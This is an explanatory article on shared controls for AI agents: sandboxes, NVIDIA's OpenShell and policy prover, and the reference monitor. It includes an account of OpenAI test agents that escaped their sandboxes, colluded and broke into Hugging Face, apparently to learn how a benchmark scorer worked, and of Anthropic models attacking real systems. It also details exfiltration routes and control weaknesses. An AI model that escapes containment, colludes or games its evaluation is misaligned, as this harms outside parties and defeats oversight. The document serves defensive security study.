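# Open agent safety platforms: shared software and hardware constraints on AI agents

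## How an AI agent can be constrained from outside the model

An open agent safety platform is a shared set of tools and rules that works outside the AI model to limit what an AI agent can reach and do. The chip company NVIDIA launched one under that name on 28 September 2026. OpenAI, Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute had each reported, within a few weeks that summer, agents acting beyond their intended boundaries, in some cases inside other companies' systems, according to NVIDIA's *Where Security Fits in an AI Agent Stack*. NVIDIA (2026) argued in its launch post that such limits have to be independent of the agent. Most parts of such a platform come from ordinary computer security, and some of the ideas are more than fifty years old.

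An agent is an AI model that pursues a task over many steps by using tools such as files, code and web services. Suppose a company sets one up to handle supplier invoices. The agent is allowed to read the one folder where invoices arrive, query an accounting service to match each invoice to an order, and draft payments. It is not allowed to send the payments, so someone in the finance department does that.

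### From text to action

A language model only produces output; other software has to act on it. Anthropic's *How tool use works*, part of its Claude documentation, describes the sequence. A developer gives the model a list of tools, each with a name and a description of the inputs it takes. To call a tool, the model outputs a structured block of text containing the tool's name and arguments. The developer's program extracts the arguments, runs the operation and sends the result back as part of the conversation. The model then responds again, and the loop repeats until a response contains no tool call or something else ends it, such as a length limit or a refusal.

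In the invoice agent, the model might ask to open a file on one pass, run a query with a supplier number on the next, and create a draft payment with an amount and a bank account on the one after that. Each time, a separate program has to open the file or contact the service, and that program can refuse. Every outside constraint on an agent depends on this separation between requesting an action and carrying it out.

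Most tools run on the developer's own machines, but Anthropic runs some of them, including web search and code execution, on its servers. The developer usually sees those calls only after they have finished, so a check that the invoice company builds into its own loop comes too late to stop them.

The harness is the software around the model. It supplies the model's context, carries out the actions the model requests, and determines when the task is done. *Natural-Language Agent Harnesses* (2026) adds other duties, including storing state between steps and recovering from failures. *What makes a harness a harness* (2026) defines a harness as software with a loop, a tool interface, a way of managing context, and control mechanisms that limit and verify what happens while the agent works.

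Actual products meet that condition very unevenly. *Don't Blame the Large Language Model* (2026) analyzed five harnesses for coding agents and found that the security component varied more than any other. One of the five, OpenCode, had permissions in the agent's logic but no runtime sandbox, which is an isolated environment that restricts the files, network and system functions a program can use. *Towards Portable Specification of the Agent Harness* (2026) explains that permissions cannot replace a sandbox because the sandbox sets the boundary, the permissions determine what the agent may do inside it without asking, and either can fail while the other holds. If the invoice agent had permission to run scripts but no sandbox, a script could open the payroll folder, and nothing underneath the harness would stop it.

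### Trained limits and enforced limits

NVIDIA divides controls into behavioural controls, which influence what an agent attempts, and infrastructure controls, which determine what it can do. Training, written instructions to the model and most harness logic are behavioural controls.

Training is valuable because it can cover situations that nobody wrote a rule for. A well-trained model may, for example, notice that a supplier's bank details have changed since last month and flag the invoice. But training doesn't guarantee this behaviour, and the text a model reads can change it. Shivam, in *Nvidia's AI safety platform will not take away agents' autonomy*, describes an agent summarising an email that contains hidden instructions to fetch confidential files and send them to an outside server. The model may treat the instructions as part of its task. Testing the model beforehand also has limits.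 *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), which the Australian Signals Directorate wrote with agencies from the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom, warns that agents may change their behaviour during an evaluation.

An enforced limit does not depend on how the model interprets the email. Software at an enforcement point checks a requested action, then allows, narrows or blocks it. Given the same policy (a machine-readable statement of what the agent may do) and the same verified configuration, it makes the same decision every time. If the policy gives the invoice agent access to one folder and the mechanism works, the agent cannot read any other folder, however persuasive the hidden text is.

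The mechanism cannot distinguish a good permitted action from a bad one. The agencies describe an agent that installs security patches and has broad write access to the file system. An insider asks it to apply a patch and also clean up the firewall logs. The agent deletes the logs because its permissions allow it. The checks worked correctly, but the policy was too broad. Even under a tight policy, a forged invoice can lead the invoice agent to draft a payment to a fraudster using only the folder, service and drafting function it is supposed to use. Only the model's judgement or the person who releases the payment can then catch the fraud.

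Where the harness falls in this division is debatable. NVIDIA considers it a poor place for a security guarantee because developers increasingly design harnesses to be modified, and because rules written around one model's behavior become outdated when a better model arrives. NVIDIA sells hardware for the layers underneath, so it has an interest in this conclusion. Still, the point can be checked in any given product by testing whether the agent, or code the agent writes, can change the program that makes the decision. A harness on a separate machine from the agent's scripts might pass this test, but one that shares its files with them would fail.

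NVIDIA's launch post compares this approach to the web browser, which made the internet safer by confining each page to a sandbox instead of trusting its code. The comparison is fair in that both rely on the sandbox rather than on what runs inside it, but it makes constraining agents look somewhat easier than it is. Most web pages need very little from the rest of the computer, whereas an invoice agent is useless without access to invoices and accounts, so the hard part for agents is deciding what access to allow.

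### The layers and the usual controls

NVIDIA describes its platform in three layers, which Help Net Security's *NVIDIA wants AI agent safety enforced in silicon* summarises. The same layers can be used to describe other systems. The application layer holds the model, its harness, its tools and its data. The runtime layer is the software that runs the agent and applies rules to it while it works. This layer includes OpenShell, an open-source software boundary for agents. The infrastructure layer is the underlying hardware and network, and includes Sentry, a hardware watchdog on a separate processor. Engineers call a control like Sentry out-of-band because it runs on a separate system that the agent cannot reach.

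The same limit can be applied at each layer. The invoice company could leave "send payment" off the list of tools, have the runtime reject any request to send a payment, and have the network hardware drop traffic to the bank. Omitting the tool is the easiest of these measures but also the weakest, because an agent that can run code may be able to send a payment without it.

The controls themselves are few, and most of them predate agents.

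| Control | What it does | For the invoice agent |
|---|---|---|
| Isolation | Confines the agent's programs to a sandbox | One folder, read-only |
| Network rules | Limit which services the agent can contact, and for what | The accounting service, for queries and drafts |
| Credentials | Give access through narrow, short-lived keys | A key that cannot release money and expires after the task |
| Identity | Distinguishes the agent from the person it works for | Its own account, separate from the clerk's |
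| Approval | Holds an action until a person decides | A clerk releases each payment |
| Logging | Records actions where the agent cannot edit the record | Every file read, query and draft |
| Stopping | Ends the agent's processes and withdraws its access | Finance or IT can halt a run midway |
| Recovery | Restores an earlier, known-good state | Delete the drafts from a bad run and start again |

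Two principles govern how to set these constraints. Least privilege means granting only the access the task needs. Default deny means refusing anything the policy does not expressly permit; Saltzer and Schroeder's *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975) describes it as basing access decisions on permission rather than exclusion. A list of forbidden actions would instead allow anything its author forgot to include. The drawback of default deny is that somebody must foresee everything the agent legitimately needs. Of NVIDIA's four security profiles for agents, only the strictest, which is for red-team runs and models without guardrails, mentions default-deny communications by name.

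A rule's usefulness often depends on how finely it distinguishes between actions. If the accounting service accepts drafts and final payments at the same network address, a rule based on addresses cannot allow one and block the other, so the enforcement point has to check the requested operation. Biometric Update's *Nvidia adds identity and delegated authority controls for AI agents* reports that OpenShell can do this, with policies that let an agent read from a service but not write to it. As a second safeguard, the accounting service itself can refuse to release money when a request uses the agent's key.

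Agents tend to gain overly broad access through their credentials and identities. The Australian Signals Directorate and its co-authors describe a procurement agent, similar to the invoice agent, to which an organisation grants wide access to finance systems, email and contracts to reduce friction. An attacker who compromises one minor tool in the agent's workflow inherits all of that access and can approve payments. The logs look normal because a trusted agent took every action. Security engineers call this pattern a confused deputy, in which a program with high privileges acts for someone who has none. Giving people and agents separate identities helps. IBM's agent identity product, for instance, can record the person as the subject of an action and the agent as the actor, so an auditor can distinguish what the person did from what the agent did in that person's name.

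The agencies warn against checking permissions only at start-up and then relying on the stored answer, since circumstances change while the agent runs. People can also decide on an agent's requests for more permissions as it makes them. Salesforce, for example, has connected OpenShell to its Slack messaging service so that users can approve or reject these requests there, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *NVIDIA Launches Open Platform to Secure Autonomous AI Agents*. How well this works depends on how carefully people read the requests, and someone who receives two hundred a day is unlikely to read them carefully.

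Stopping and recovery limit the damage once something else has failed, but they work far better on some actions than on others. The company can delete a draft payment but may be unable to recover a sent one, which is why the invoice agent's line is drawn between drafting and sending. An abrupt halt is also not always safe. For machines that act in the physical world, NVIDIA recommends moving to a state approved in advance, which may mean continuing to operate under control.

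### The reference monitor

One test of whether controls can hold against a capable agent comes from the era of shared mainframes. *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (Anderson, 1972), a report to the US Air Force, examined computers that people with different security clearances had to use at the same time. The study's panel worried about malicious users who have legitimate access and can write and run any kind of program. Barriers against outsiders don't stop such users. An agent with a code tool is in much the same position, whatever its intentions.

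The panel's answer was the reference monitor, a mechanism that checks every attempt by a program to use a file, a device or another program against a list of authorised uses. The list can be a matrix with a row for each user or program, a column for each thing it might use, and the permitted operations in the cells. The invoice agent's row would have "read" under the invoice folder, "query" under the accounting records, "create" under payment drafts, and nothing under payment release.

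Anderson set three requirements for the mechanism:

1. It must always be invoked. If some programs escape the check, they become part of the security apparatus and have to meet the same standards.
2. It must be tamper-proof, since a check that a user can alter protects nothing.
3. It must be small enough for people to analyse and test completely. Otherwise nobody can know that it works in every case.

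The report then applies these requirements to a commercial system of the time, the Honeywell 635 computer with its GCOS III operating system. The hardware confined each user's program to its own area of memory, so it served as a kind of reference monitor. But programs had to call the operating system to read or write data, and most of the operating system ran with the memory check suspended, so the check was not always invoked. If the operating system itself was the monitor, then the monitor had between 200,000 and 300,000 instructions, far too many to verify. Nor was the system safe from tampering, since testers had already broken in several times.

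Anderson also doubted that break-in tests could prove a system secure. The tests can reveal flaws, but if testers fail to break in, the system's security remains unknown.

For agents, constant invocation is the requirement that a vendor's wording can most easily blur. One of NVIDIA's design rules is to check every effect an agent has, but its minimum for all deployments is narrower: every "in-scope, high-impact effect" must cross an enforcement point. The protection therefore depends on what the vendor puts in scope, though NVIDIA does ask that security claims state the exact paths they cover. Tamper-resistance is the argument for moving the check out of the agent's process, and perhaps onto another processor. Size gets the least attention, and none of NVIDIA's five design rules limits it. A sandbox that relies on a general-purpose operating system has the problem Anderson found in GCOS III,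 on a larger scale, because such systems now run to millions of lines of code.

Even a perfect reference monitor would leave many risks unaddressed. Anderson's concept assumes that the system identifies each user with certainty, that the premises and communication lines are secure, and that the hardware works. The monitor also checks each reference separately, so it would allow the forged invoice.

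### What "open" can mean

"Open" in the platform's name has at least three meanings. Open code means that anyone may read, run and change the software, as they can with OpenShell under its permissive Apache 2.0 licence. An open specification is a published description precise enough for a competitor to build a compatible product without using the original code. *Towards Portable Specification of the Agent Harness* attempts to provide one and describes, among other things, a permission model that sorts actions into automatic, needing approval and prohibited. Open governance requires a body that decides on changes and in which no single company can make the final decision alone.

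Open code, open specifications and open governance can each exist without the others. The Open Secure AI Alliance's *AI security has to be built in the open*, which makes the public case for an industry coalition under the Linux Foundation, relies mainly on the argument that defenders can examine open systems, adapt them and run them on infrastructure they control. Open code is enough for that. It would let the invoice company study the boundary around its agent, which matters directly for whether anyone can verify the mechanism. The company would need an open specification to move its policy to another vendor's runtime and have "draft but do not send" mean the same thing there. If the original vendor changed that meaning in a new release, only open governance would give the company's side a formal say.

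These distinctions separate a shared platform from one firm's product that many firms use. NVIDIA counts more than 100 organisations working with its technology, including Anthropic and Microsoft, which is evidence of interest but does not give any of them a vote in how it is run. HotHardware's *NVIDIA Rallies Over 100 Partners For Open Agent Safety Platform Launch* reports that Sentry runs only on NVIDIA's own servers. It also notes that AMD, Google, Intel, Meta and OpenAI are missing from the partner list, and attributes their absence to competition in AI chips.

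## The July 2026 intrusion at Hugging Face

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing got out of their sandboxes and broke into Hugging Face, an online platform where people share AI models and datasets. Hugging Face, OpenAI and METR, an independent evaluator of AI models, have each published an account. The accounts agree on most of the sequence of events but differ on what the agents were seeking.

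### From a test to another company's servers

The agents were working on ExploitGym, a benchmark that measures whether a model can find and exploit software flaws. To see the models' full ability, OpenAI ran them without many of the safeguards on its public products and relied on sandboxes to contain them. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), these sandboxes had no direct internet access. But they could contact an internal package service, which agents used to install software, and that service could reach the internet.

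By 8 July agents had found a way out through the package service. On 10 July one of them found 14 working Hugging Face user credentials in a public dataset and shared them with the others. The next day agents ran commands on Hugging Face's production servers. According to the technical report OpenAI published with its summary, the agents went from access to one server to administrative access across several groups of machines in under 13 hours. Hugging Face cut off their access on 13 July.

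OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents and meant each to work alone. METR's investigators found that about 1,200 of them had communicated through an improvised message board inside the package service, and that about 700 joined the attack (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*). About 95% of the attackers ran on a research model that OpenAI never intended to release, and the rest ran on the publicly available GPT-5.6 Sol. Of 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours when the attack began, more than 90% took part. A few refused, and OpenAI quotes one that called the activity "clearly unethical".

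Hugging Face inferred that the agents wanted to steal the benchmark's solutions. Wijk and colleagues, who could read the agents' reasoning as well as see their actions, concluded that the agents mainly wanted to learn how the automatic scorer worked. Many had been given tasks that were impossible as written. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the benchmark's 898 tasks, and those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board. The agents with impossible tasks already had the answer the scorer required, but they had obtained it in an unintended way and believed the scorer would check for that. OpenAI's version of the scorer did not, so the attack could not have improved their scores.

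METR gives the stronger account of motive, but the transcripts were so long that the investigators had to delegate much of the reading to GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models in the attack. They cannot rule out that the model misled them.

The agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and took full control of at least one. They collected credentials for the company's cloud accounts, private network and messaging system, and downloaded four private code repositories. They also proposed a change to Hugging Face's source code, but it was never included in a release. The agents opened five customer datasets, all apparently connected to ExploitGym or a related benchmark, and read some operational records of search queries. Hugging Face found no effect on other public models, datasets, applications or packages.

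Before reaching Hugging Face, the agents also took over an application that a customer was running on Modal, a cloud provider, and used it as a base. On 19 July, agents gained administrator access to one of OpenAI's own research clusters. OpenAI reports that its customers' data was not affected.

### The investigation and the argument over open models

Hugging Face noticed the intrusion before OpenAI did, through a system that uses language models to sort security alerts. The company disclosed the intrusion on 16 July without knowing whose agents were responsible. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes how staff used AI agents to analyse a log of more than 17,000 events, doing in hours what would usually take days. Schneier (2026), in *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face*, reprinted the summary of a fuller timeline, which covers about 17,600 actions between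 9 and 13 July. Some of the evidence came from logs that Hugging Face retrieved from the agents' outside base. The summary refers to a single agent, whereas METR counted hundreds, which suggests that a victim has trouble telling agents apart when they share credentials and a base.

Hugging Face first tried to do this analysis with leading commercial models, which run on their providers' servers, but the providers' safety filters blocked its requests. The requests contained real attack commands in bulk, and the filters could not distinguish an incident responder from an attacker. Hugging Face switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese developer Z.ai, which anyone can download and run on their own machines. Running the model on its own machines also kept the attack data, including the stolen credentials, inside the company.

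Supporters of open models see the episode as a practical case of defenders needing a model that no outside company can switch off. Hugging Face advises other organisations to have such a model vetted and ready before an incident. The episode also supports the opposite argument, because a model that will examine attack code for anybody has no provider who can refuse an attacker. OpenAI warns that open-source models will soon match the abilities its agents showed in July, and that people may use them to attack deliberately. Hugging Face did not side fully with either camp, and wrote that its experience was no argument against safety measures on hosted models.

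METR's investigators ran into similar filters when they used GPT-5.6 Sol, and OpenAI turned the filters off for them. Providers could do the same for incident responders whose identity they have checked in advance. That would have solved Hugging Face's first problem, but the company would still have had to send live credentials to an outsider.

### Which controls failed

OpenAI had most of the usual controls in some form. The controls failed in different ways, and only some of the failures were software faults.

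| Control | What went wrong | Main cause |
|---|---|---|
| Isolation | Agents left each other messages in a shared service, and some took over the virtual machine around their sandbox | A service that did not separate its users; sandboxes weaker than OpenAI now requires |
| Network access | Network controls refused direct connections, but the package service offered an indirect route | Previously unknown flaws in a service with its own internet access |
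| Credentials | OpenAI's research workloads shared one login until early July; Hugging Face users had left working keys in public | Configuration |
| Monitoring | OpenAI's monitors for models' written reasoning did not cover these tests | Configuration |
| Human response | Staff saw warning signs in May and June, and testing continued | Judgement and escalation |

The human failures began well before the intrusion. In late May an internal team saw an agent using a message board and reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June a security alert led responders to an ExploitGym run, where they found both the board and signs that agents were using the package service to reach other parts of the network. The on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the run. A week later the agents' activity caused a complete outage of the package service. OpenAI took the service offline, closed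 the routes it had found and rebuilt the service, but the leaders of the response did not understand the significance of the message board. Cybersecurity tests resumed on 7 July, and agents reached the internet again the next day. OpenAI stopped the tests only after an alert on 19 July.

OpenAI argues that controls it already had would have made a large difference. By its estimate, its current monitoring of models' reasoning would have paged the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. That estimate may be too favourable, because OpenAI tested the monitoring in hindsight, after improving its methods using what it learned from the incident. It also found that agents' tendency to compromise infrastructure during ExploitGym can fall more than a hundredfold when they run with the harness and written instructions from its public products. That is a large reduction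 for behavioural controls, but a hundredfold cut from 700 attackers would still leave seven, and in this incident a single agent found the credentials that the rest used.

Almost all of the evidence on why the controls failed comes from OpenAI. METR's agreement with OpenAI excluded the effectiveness of safeguards, and OpenAI could redact non-public information from the investigators' report. The investigators state that, apart from the redactions they marked, OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions.

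### Boundary or configuration

A better boundary would have most directly addressed the first two failures in the table. In Anderson's terms, the package service was part of the security mechanism, whether or not OpenAI treated it that way, because it could make connections that the agents could not. It needed the same scrutiny as the sandbox. OpenAI has since removed the service from the research environment where the tests ran. It now requires high-risk code to run in virtual machines behind two separate layers of network control, so that a flaw in one layer should not be enough to let the code out. NVIDIA has claimed that its platform could have prevented the intrusion, and the most relevant part of its design is an independent network check.

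In Anthropic's incidents that year, by contrast, the agents had no boundary to break because their test machines were connected to the internet. The instructions had told Claude, Anthropic's model, that it had no internet access. Anthropic found three such incidents, across six runs, when it reviewed 141,006 cybersecurity test runs after OpenAI's disclosure. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) identifies the evaluation partner as Irregular and reports that Anthropic attributed the connection to a misunderstanding between the two companies. The models mistook real organisations' systems for part of the exercise. One model attacked a company's website in four runs, and another put a malicious package in a public software repository, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models*. That later, wider search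 found the four incidents Anthropic already knew of, all in tests from the same partner, and no others of similar or worse severity.

Default deny would have helped, provided that opening the internet connection took a deliberate step that both companies could see. Routinely trying to reach an outside address from each test machine before the model started work would probably have helped too. A stronger sandbox would not have helped if somebody had still connected it to the internet by mistake. The sentence in the instructions blocked nothing, and it gave the model a reason to treat any system it found as a permitted target.

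At OpenAI the two kinds of failure made each other worse. The flaws in the package service were new, but an active monitor or a decision to stop on 27 June could have limited what the agents did with them. Better boundaries reduce how often an organisation has to rely on such decisions, but somebody still has to choose which services an agent can reach and which tests the monitors cover.

A boundary at OpenAI also would not protect Hugging Face from an attacker who deliberately runs similar agents without a sandbox, so Hugging Face depends on its own controls against such an attacker. It has closed the flaws that the agents used to get in and replaced the affected credentials. The agents had done much of their damage over a weekend, and Hugging Face has changed its alerting so that a severe alert reaches a responder within minutes on any day of the week.

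### Consequences for OpenAI

OpenAI disabled ExploitGym, and by 25 July it had stopped all training and use of the research model behind most of the attack. It also paused reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release. In this stage of training, a model practises tasks and earns rewards for success. On 26 August OpenAI's largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold, while some other research was slowly resuming.

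OpenAI also now expects responders to a severe alert to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. In June, the staff on call had looked for a reason to stop and found none, which would not have been enough to continue under the new rule.

Hugging Face's chief executive called for the release of the attack's details and for $100 million worth of computing for cyber defence, according to ITPro's *Hugging Face CEO calls for ‘radical transparency’ in wake of OpenAI attack*. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, later subpoenaed OpenAI on 30 September and sued it on 16 November. The state accuses the company of unfair business practices, including misleading the public about safety, and of creating a public nuisance.

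The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* calls the attack "entirely foreseeable". Agents had already reached the internet through the same package service in May, which supports that claim, although OpenAI's best defence is that the flaws used in the attack were previously unknown. The complaint's claim that OpenAI learned of its loss of control from Hugging Face is less convincing. According to OpenAI's technical report, the company received an internal alert on 19 July and contacted Hugging Face the next day. Even by that account, OpenAI found out eight days after its agents had broken in.

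The state also alleges that OpenAI obstructed its inquiry and that the company has admitted to losing control more than 80 times during testing. In Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026), a company spokesperson replies that the suit appears to single out OpenAI over a challenge that every major AI lab has identified. Anthropic's incidents give the spokesperson's claim some support, but they are not evidence about whether OpenAI ignored its own warnings.

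No court had ruled on the claims when International Business Times UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* described the case in November. The state wants $2,500 from each defendant for every proven violation, plus any profits from the alleged misconduct. It also wants binding court orders, which probably matter more than the fines for how companies contain agents, because a judge could end up deciding which safeguards an internal test must have.

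## OpenShell, an open-source software boundary for agents

OpenShell is the runtime layer of NVIDIA's platform. It confines an agent to a sandbox, sends the agent's network connections through a separate program that checks each one, and keeps real passwords and keys out of the sandbox. The invoice company could run one agent this way on a laptop, or hundreds on a cluster of servers.

### From release to version 0.1

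NVIDIA released OpenShell in March 2026. On 16 March, according to NVIDIA's *Release Notes*, the company opened an early preview of NemoClaw, a companion package that uses OpenShell. NVIDIA labelled the first version of OpenShell alpha software, for one developer with one environment and one gateway.

The first edition of NVIDIA's *How OpenShell Works* describes every sandbox as a pod (a small group of containers) in Kubernetes, a system for running containers across many machines. Containers separate programs from one another, but the programs still share the host machine's kernel, the core of its operating system. According to NVIDIA's *OpenShell v0.0.37*, that version also let sandboxes use Docker or Podman, two common container tools, or small virtual machines.

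Two releases in May relate to problems that OpenShell still has. NVIDIA's *OpenShell v0.0.41* (2026), from 14 May, introduced agent-driven policy management, in which an agent proposes changes to its own permissions. Four days later, NVIDIA's *OpenShell v0.0.43* (2026) changed how sandboxes use DNS, the service that turns a name such as example.com into a network address. A program can send data out of a sandbox by putting it in the names it looks up, so NVIDIA removed DNS from one component to prevent this.

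By mid-July NemoClaw was using version 0.0.85 of NVIDIA's OpenShell. Version numbers reached at least 0.0.116 before 0.1.0, and the latest version in NVIDIA's documentation is 0.1.7. NVIDIA lists a stable release cadence and new isolation mechanisms among the changes in the 0.1.x series.

The biggest change in 0.1.x was to move the supervisor, the program that checks the agent's requests, outside the sandbox workload. A later edition of *How OpenShell Works*, still from the 0.0.x series, describes a supervisor inside every sandbox workload that started the agent as a restricted process. An agent that broke those restrictions would have been in the same workload as the program that enforced the network rules and handled the credentials.

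### The four parts

NVIDIA divides the current design into sandboxes, supervisors, a gateway and a policy prover.

The sandbox contains the agent and a small amount of OpenShell software, which starts the agent, applies limits to it and reports each connection the agent tries to make. NVIDIA's *Architecture* treats everything in the sandbox as exposed to the agent, so this software makes no policy decisions and stores no service credentials.

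The supervisor checks each request against the policy, adds credentials where the policy permits, and opens the real connection. With Docker or Podman it runs in its own container, with Kubernetes in its own pod, and with a virtual machine as a process on the host.

The gateway manages all the sandboxes. It authenticates users, stores policies and credentials, and delivers them to the supervisors. Each time a sandbox runs, the gateway issues access tokens that work only for that run. An administrator can also use the gateway to impose one policy on every sandbox. This is convenient for a large company, but it makes the gateway the most valuable target in the system, since anyone who took it over could use the same feature to loosen the policy on every sandbox.

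The policy prover analyses what a policy would allow. It runs inside the gateway, and developers can also run it as a separate command before putting a policy into use.

OpenShell starts the agent only after the supervisor has confirmed that the boundary is in place. If the supervisor later loses its connection to the sandbox, the sandbox freezes the agent. If the supervisor does not reconnect within a short period, OpenShell ends the workload.

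### A policy for the invoice agent

OpenShell policies are text files in YAML, a format for settings. The example below follows NVIDIA's *Customize Sandbox Policies* and *Policy Schema Reference*, but its folders and addresses are invented.

```yaml
version: 1

# Fixed when OpenShell creates the sandbox
filesystem_policy:
  include_workdir: true
  read_only: [/usr, /lib, /etc, /data/invoices]
  read_write: [/tmp]
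landlock:
  compatibility: hard_requirement
process:
  run_as_user: "1500"
  run_as_group: "1500"

# Can change while the agent runs
network_policies:
  accounting:
    endpoints:
      - host: accounts.example.com
        port: 443
        protocol: rest
        enforcement: enforce
        rules:
          - allow:
              method: GET
              path: "/v1/orders/*"
          - allow:
              method: POST
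              path: "/v1/drafts"
    binaries:
      - path: /usr/bin/python3
```

The agent can read the invoice folder but not change it. It cannot open the payroll folder, which appears in neither list of paths. On the network, Python programs may retrieve orders (GET) and submit drafts (POST). They cannot release payments, because the file does not list that action and anything unlisted is denied by default.

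OpenShell locks the file, Landlock and process settings when it creates the sandbox. To give the agent access to a second folder, the company has to destroy the sandbox and create a new one. Similarly, Linux lets a process tighten its own Landlock restrictions but never loosen them.

The network rules and the credentials attached to the sandbox can change while the agent works, although a new environment variable reaches only processes that start afterwards. When the rules change, the supervisor closes connections that it opened under the old ones, even if a download is in progress. The gateway rejects an invalid policy and leaves the current one in force. If an invalid policy reaches the supervisor anyway, the supervisor by default denies all new outbound traffic until it receives a valid one. A company that cares more about availability can set the supervisor to keep the last valid policy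 instead.

### Limits on the agent's own processes

Three limits apply inside the sandbox, and the kernel enforces all of them. They also cover any program that the agent writes and runs.

Landlock is a Linux feature that restricts which files a process can open. NVIDIA's *OpenShell Security Best Practices for Controls, Risks, and Configuration Guidance* describes a mandatory set of Landlock rules that hides OpenShell's private files from the agent. The sandbox does not start if the kernel cannot apply these rules. The rules require the version of Landlock introduced in Linux 6.2, which can stop a program from emptying a file it is not allowed to write to.

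OpenShell applies the company's own file rules less strictly by default. In this "best effort" mode, it may skip a path it cannot apply and record a high-severity warning. The invoice policy uses `hard_requirement` instead, so a mistyped folder name would stop the sandbox from starting.

Seccomp filters system calls, the requests a program makes to the kernel. OpenShell blocks calls that could help a program escape its container, inspect another process or get around the filters. It also blocks most kinds of network socket. Users have no setting to turn these filters off.

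Finally, the agent runs as an ordinary user without administrator powers, and OpenShell rejects any policy that specifies the administrator account. Linux identifies users by number, so an agent running as user 1500 has user 1500's permissions on any shared folder that the company connects to the sandbox. NVIDIA recommends giving the agent a number that nobody else uses.

### One request from the invoice agent

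Suppose an invoice refers to order 4417, and the agent writes a short Python script to look up the order. The script needs a key for the accounting service, but the sandbox contains only a placeholder, `openshell:resolve:env:ACCOUNTS_KEY`, which the script uses in place of the key.

1. The script tries to open a connection to accounts.example.com. Seccomp pauses the attempt while OpenShell's software in the sandbox identifies the calling program from the kernel's process records. OpenShell takes a cryptographic fingerprint of the program the first time it sees it, and denies access if the program file later changes.
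2. The sandbox passes the attempt to the supervisor over a private channel, which is the only route out.
3. The supervisor looks for a rule that matches the host, port and program. It also looks up the address itself and refuses internal addresses that the policy does not cover.
4. The supervisor decrypts the traffic and reads the request inside. It can do this because programs in the sandbox trust a temporary certificate that OpenShell creates for them. A GET request for `/v1/orders/4417` matches the first rule.
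5. The supervisor replaces the placeholder with the real key.
6. It sends the request to the accounting service over its own connection and relays the answer to the script.

If the script had tried to release a payment through the same service, step 4 would have ended with a refusal and a description of the rule it broke.

The fifth step also depends on the stored credential's profile, which lists the hosts, ports and paths where the supervisor may use it. The network policy does not normally extend that list. If somebody mistakenly allowed the agent to contact a fraudster's server and the agent tried to send the placeholder there, the supervisor would reject the request and log a `credential_endpoint_mismatch`. NVIDIA warns developers not to respond to this error by widening the network policy.

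The swap protects the key from theft, and a stolen placeholder is useless outside the sandbox. It protects much less against misuse, because the supervisor will attach the key to any draft that the rules allow. An agent that acts on a forged invoice therefore doesn't need to see the key.

### The policy prover

A reviewer can read the invoice policy in a minute, but real policies may contain dozens of interacting rules, along with access that comes from stored credentials. *Policy Prover*, a page about a third-party tool for OpenShell, gives the example of a list of permitted destinations that allows far too much access because its port range contains a wildcard.

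The prover treats the problem as a search. The operator writes a maximum policy, M, which sets the boundary of what any agent may ever do. Somebody then proposes a candidate policy, C. The prover looks for an action x such that

C allows x, and M does not allow x.

*Maximum Policy Envelope Spike*, an engineering experiment in OpenShell's repository, shows how this works. It describes an action with six variables: the program, host, port, layer, method and path. The layer variable separates rules about whole connections from rules about the requests inside them. A solver called Z3, which finds values that satisfy a set of logical conditions or proves that none exist, searches for an action that the candidate would permit but the boundary forbids. If Z3 proves that there is none, the candidate stays inside the boundary for every combination of the six variables, including paths that no tester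 would think to try.

Two permissions that look harmless can exceed the boundary together. Suppose the company's maximum policy allows Python to read orders from the accounting service, and allows curl, a common file-transfer program, to upload payment notices to an outside supplier portal. An employee who wants the agent to do both jobs adds curl to the existing accounting rule's list of programs and the portal to its list of destinations. The operator has approved both curl and the portal.

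But an OpenShell rule lets every listed program reach every listed destination, so the edited rule grants four combinations:

| | Accounting service | Supplier portal |
|---|---|---|
| Python | Inside the boundary | Outside |
| curl | Outside | Inside the boundary |

The prover would return one of the two outside combinations, such as Python sending a POST request to the portal's upload page on port 443. This combination would let the scripts that read the company's accounts send data straight to an outside party. Splitting the rule into two, each with one program and one destination, removes the problem, so the search finds nothing.

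The gateway separately guards against the same mistake when the employee uses OpenShell's command for small updates, by rejecting a change that would grant a combination the employee did not ask for. The prover is more general because it also checks policies written out in full.

A clean result covers only the permissions that the prover models. Even with two separate rules, a Python script could read an order, save it in the temporary folder and start curl to upload it to the portal, all without leaving the boundary. The six variables describe single network actions, so they cannot represent a file passing from one program to another. NVIDIA's product page accurately refers to "modeled permissions".

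An earlier prototype checked for something closer to what the invoice company wants to know. *Harden Sandbox Policy*, a set of instructions for using the prototype, describes searches for routes by which data could leave and for ways to write to a service despite a read-only rule. The prototype took account of what each credential and program could do. This kind of check is more useful but harder to do reliably, because somebody has to correctly describe what every program can do, and a general-purpose language such as Python can do almost anything.

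The prover's result also depends on the maximum policy the operator sets. If that policy allows the agent to release payments, the prover will accept a candidate that allows it too.

### OpenShell as a reference monitor

For network connections, OpenShell comes close to meeting Anderson's requirement that programs can never go around a reference monitor. Under Docker and Podman the agent's container has no networking, and a virtual machine has no network device, so a program that ignores the supervisor can't reach the network. Kubernetes, however, lets an administrator declare network rules but leaves their enforcement to a plug-in that the administrator chooses, and some plug-ins don't enforce them. If the plug-in didn't enforce the rules, seccomp would still redirect connections, but the second barrier would be missing. NVIDIA tells operators to check that their plug-in enforces the rules.

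DNS remains a partial exception. A policy may use a wildcard, such as every address ending in example.com, to name the destinations of some connections that the supervisor does not inspect. The supervisor then answers lookups for any matching name, so a program can hide data in the names it looks up. NVIDIA recommends exact names and notes that logging failed lookups does not close the channel.

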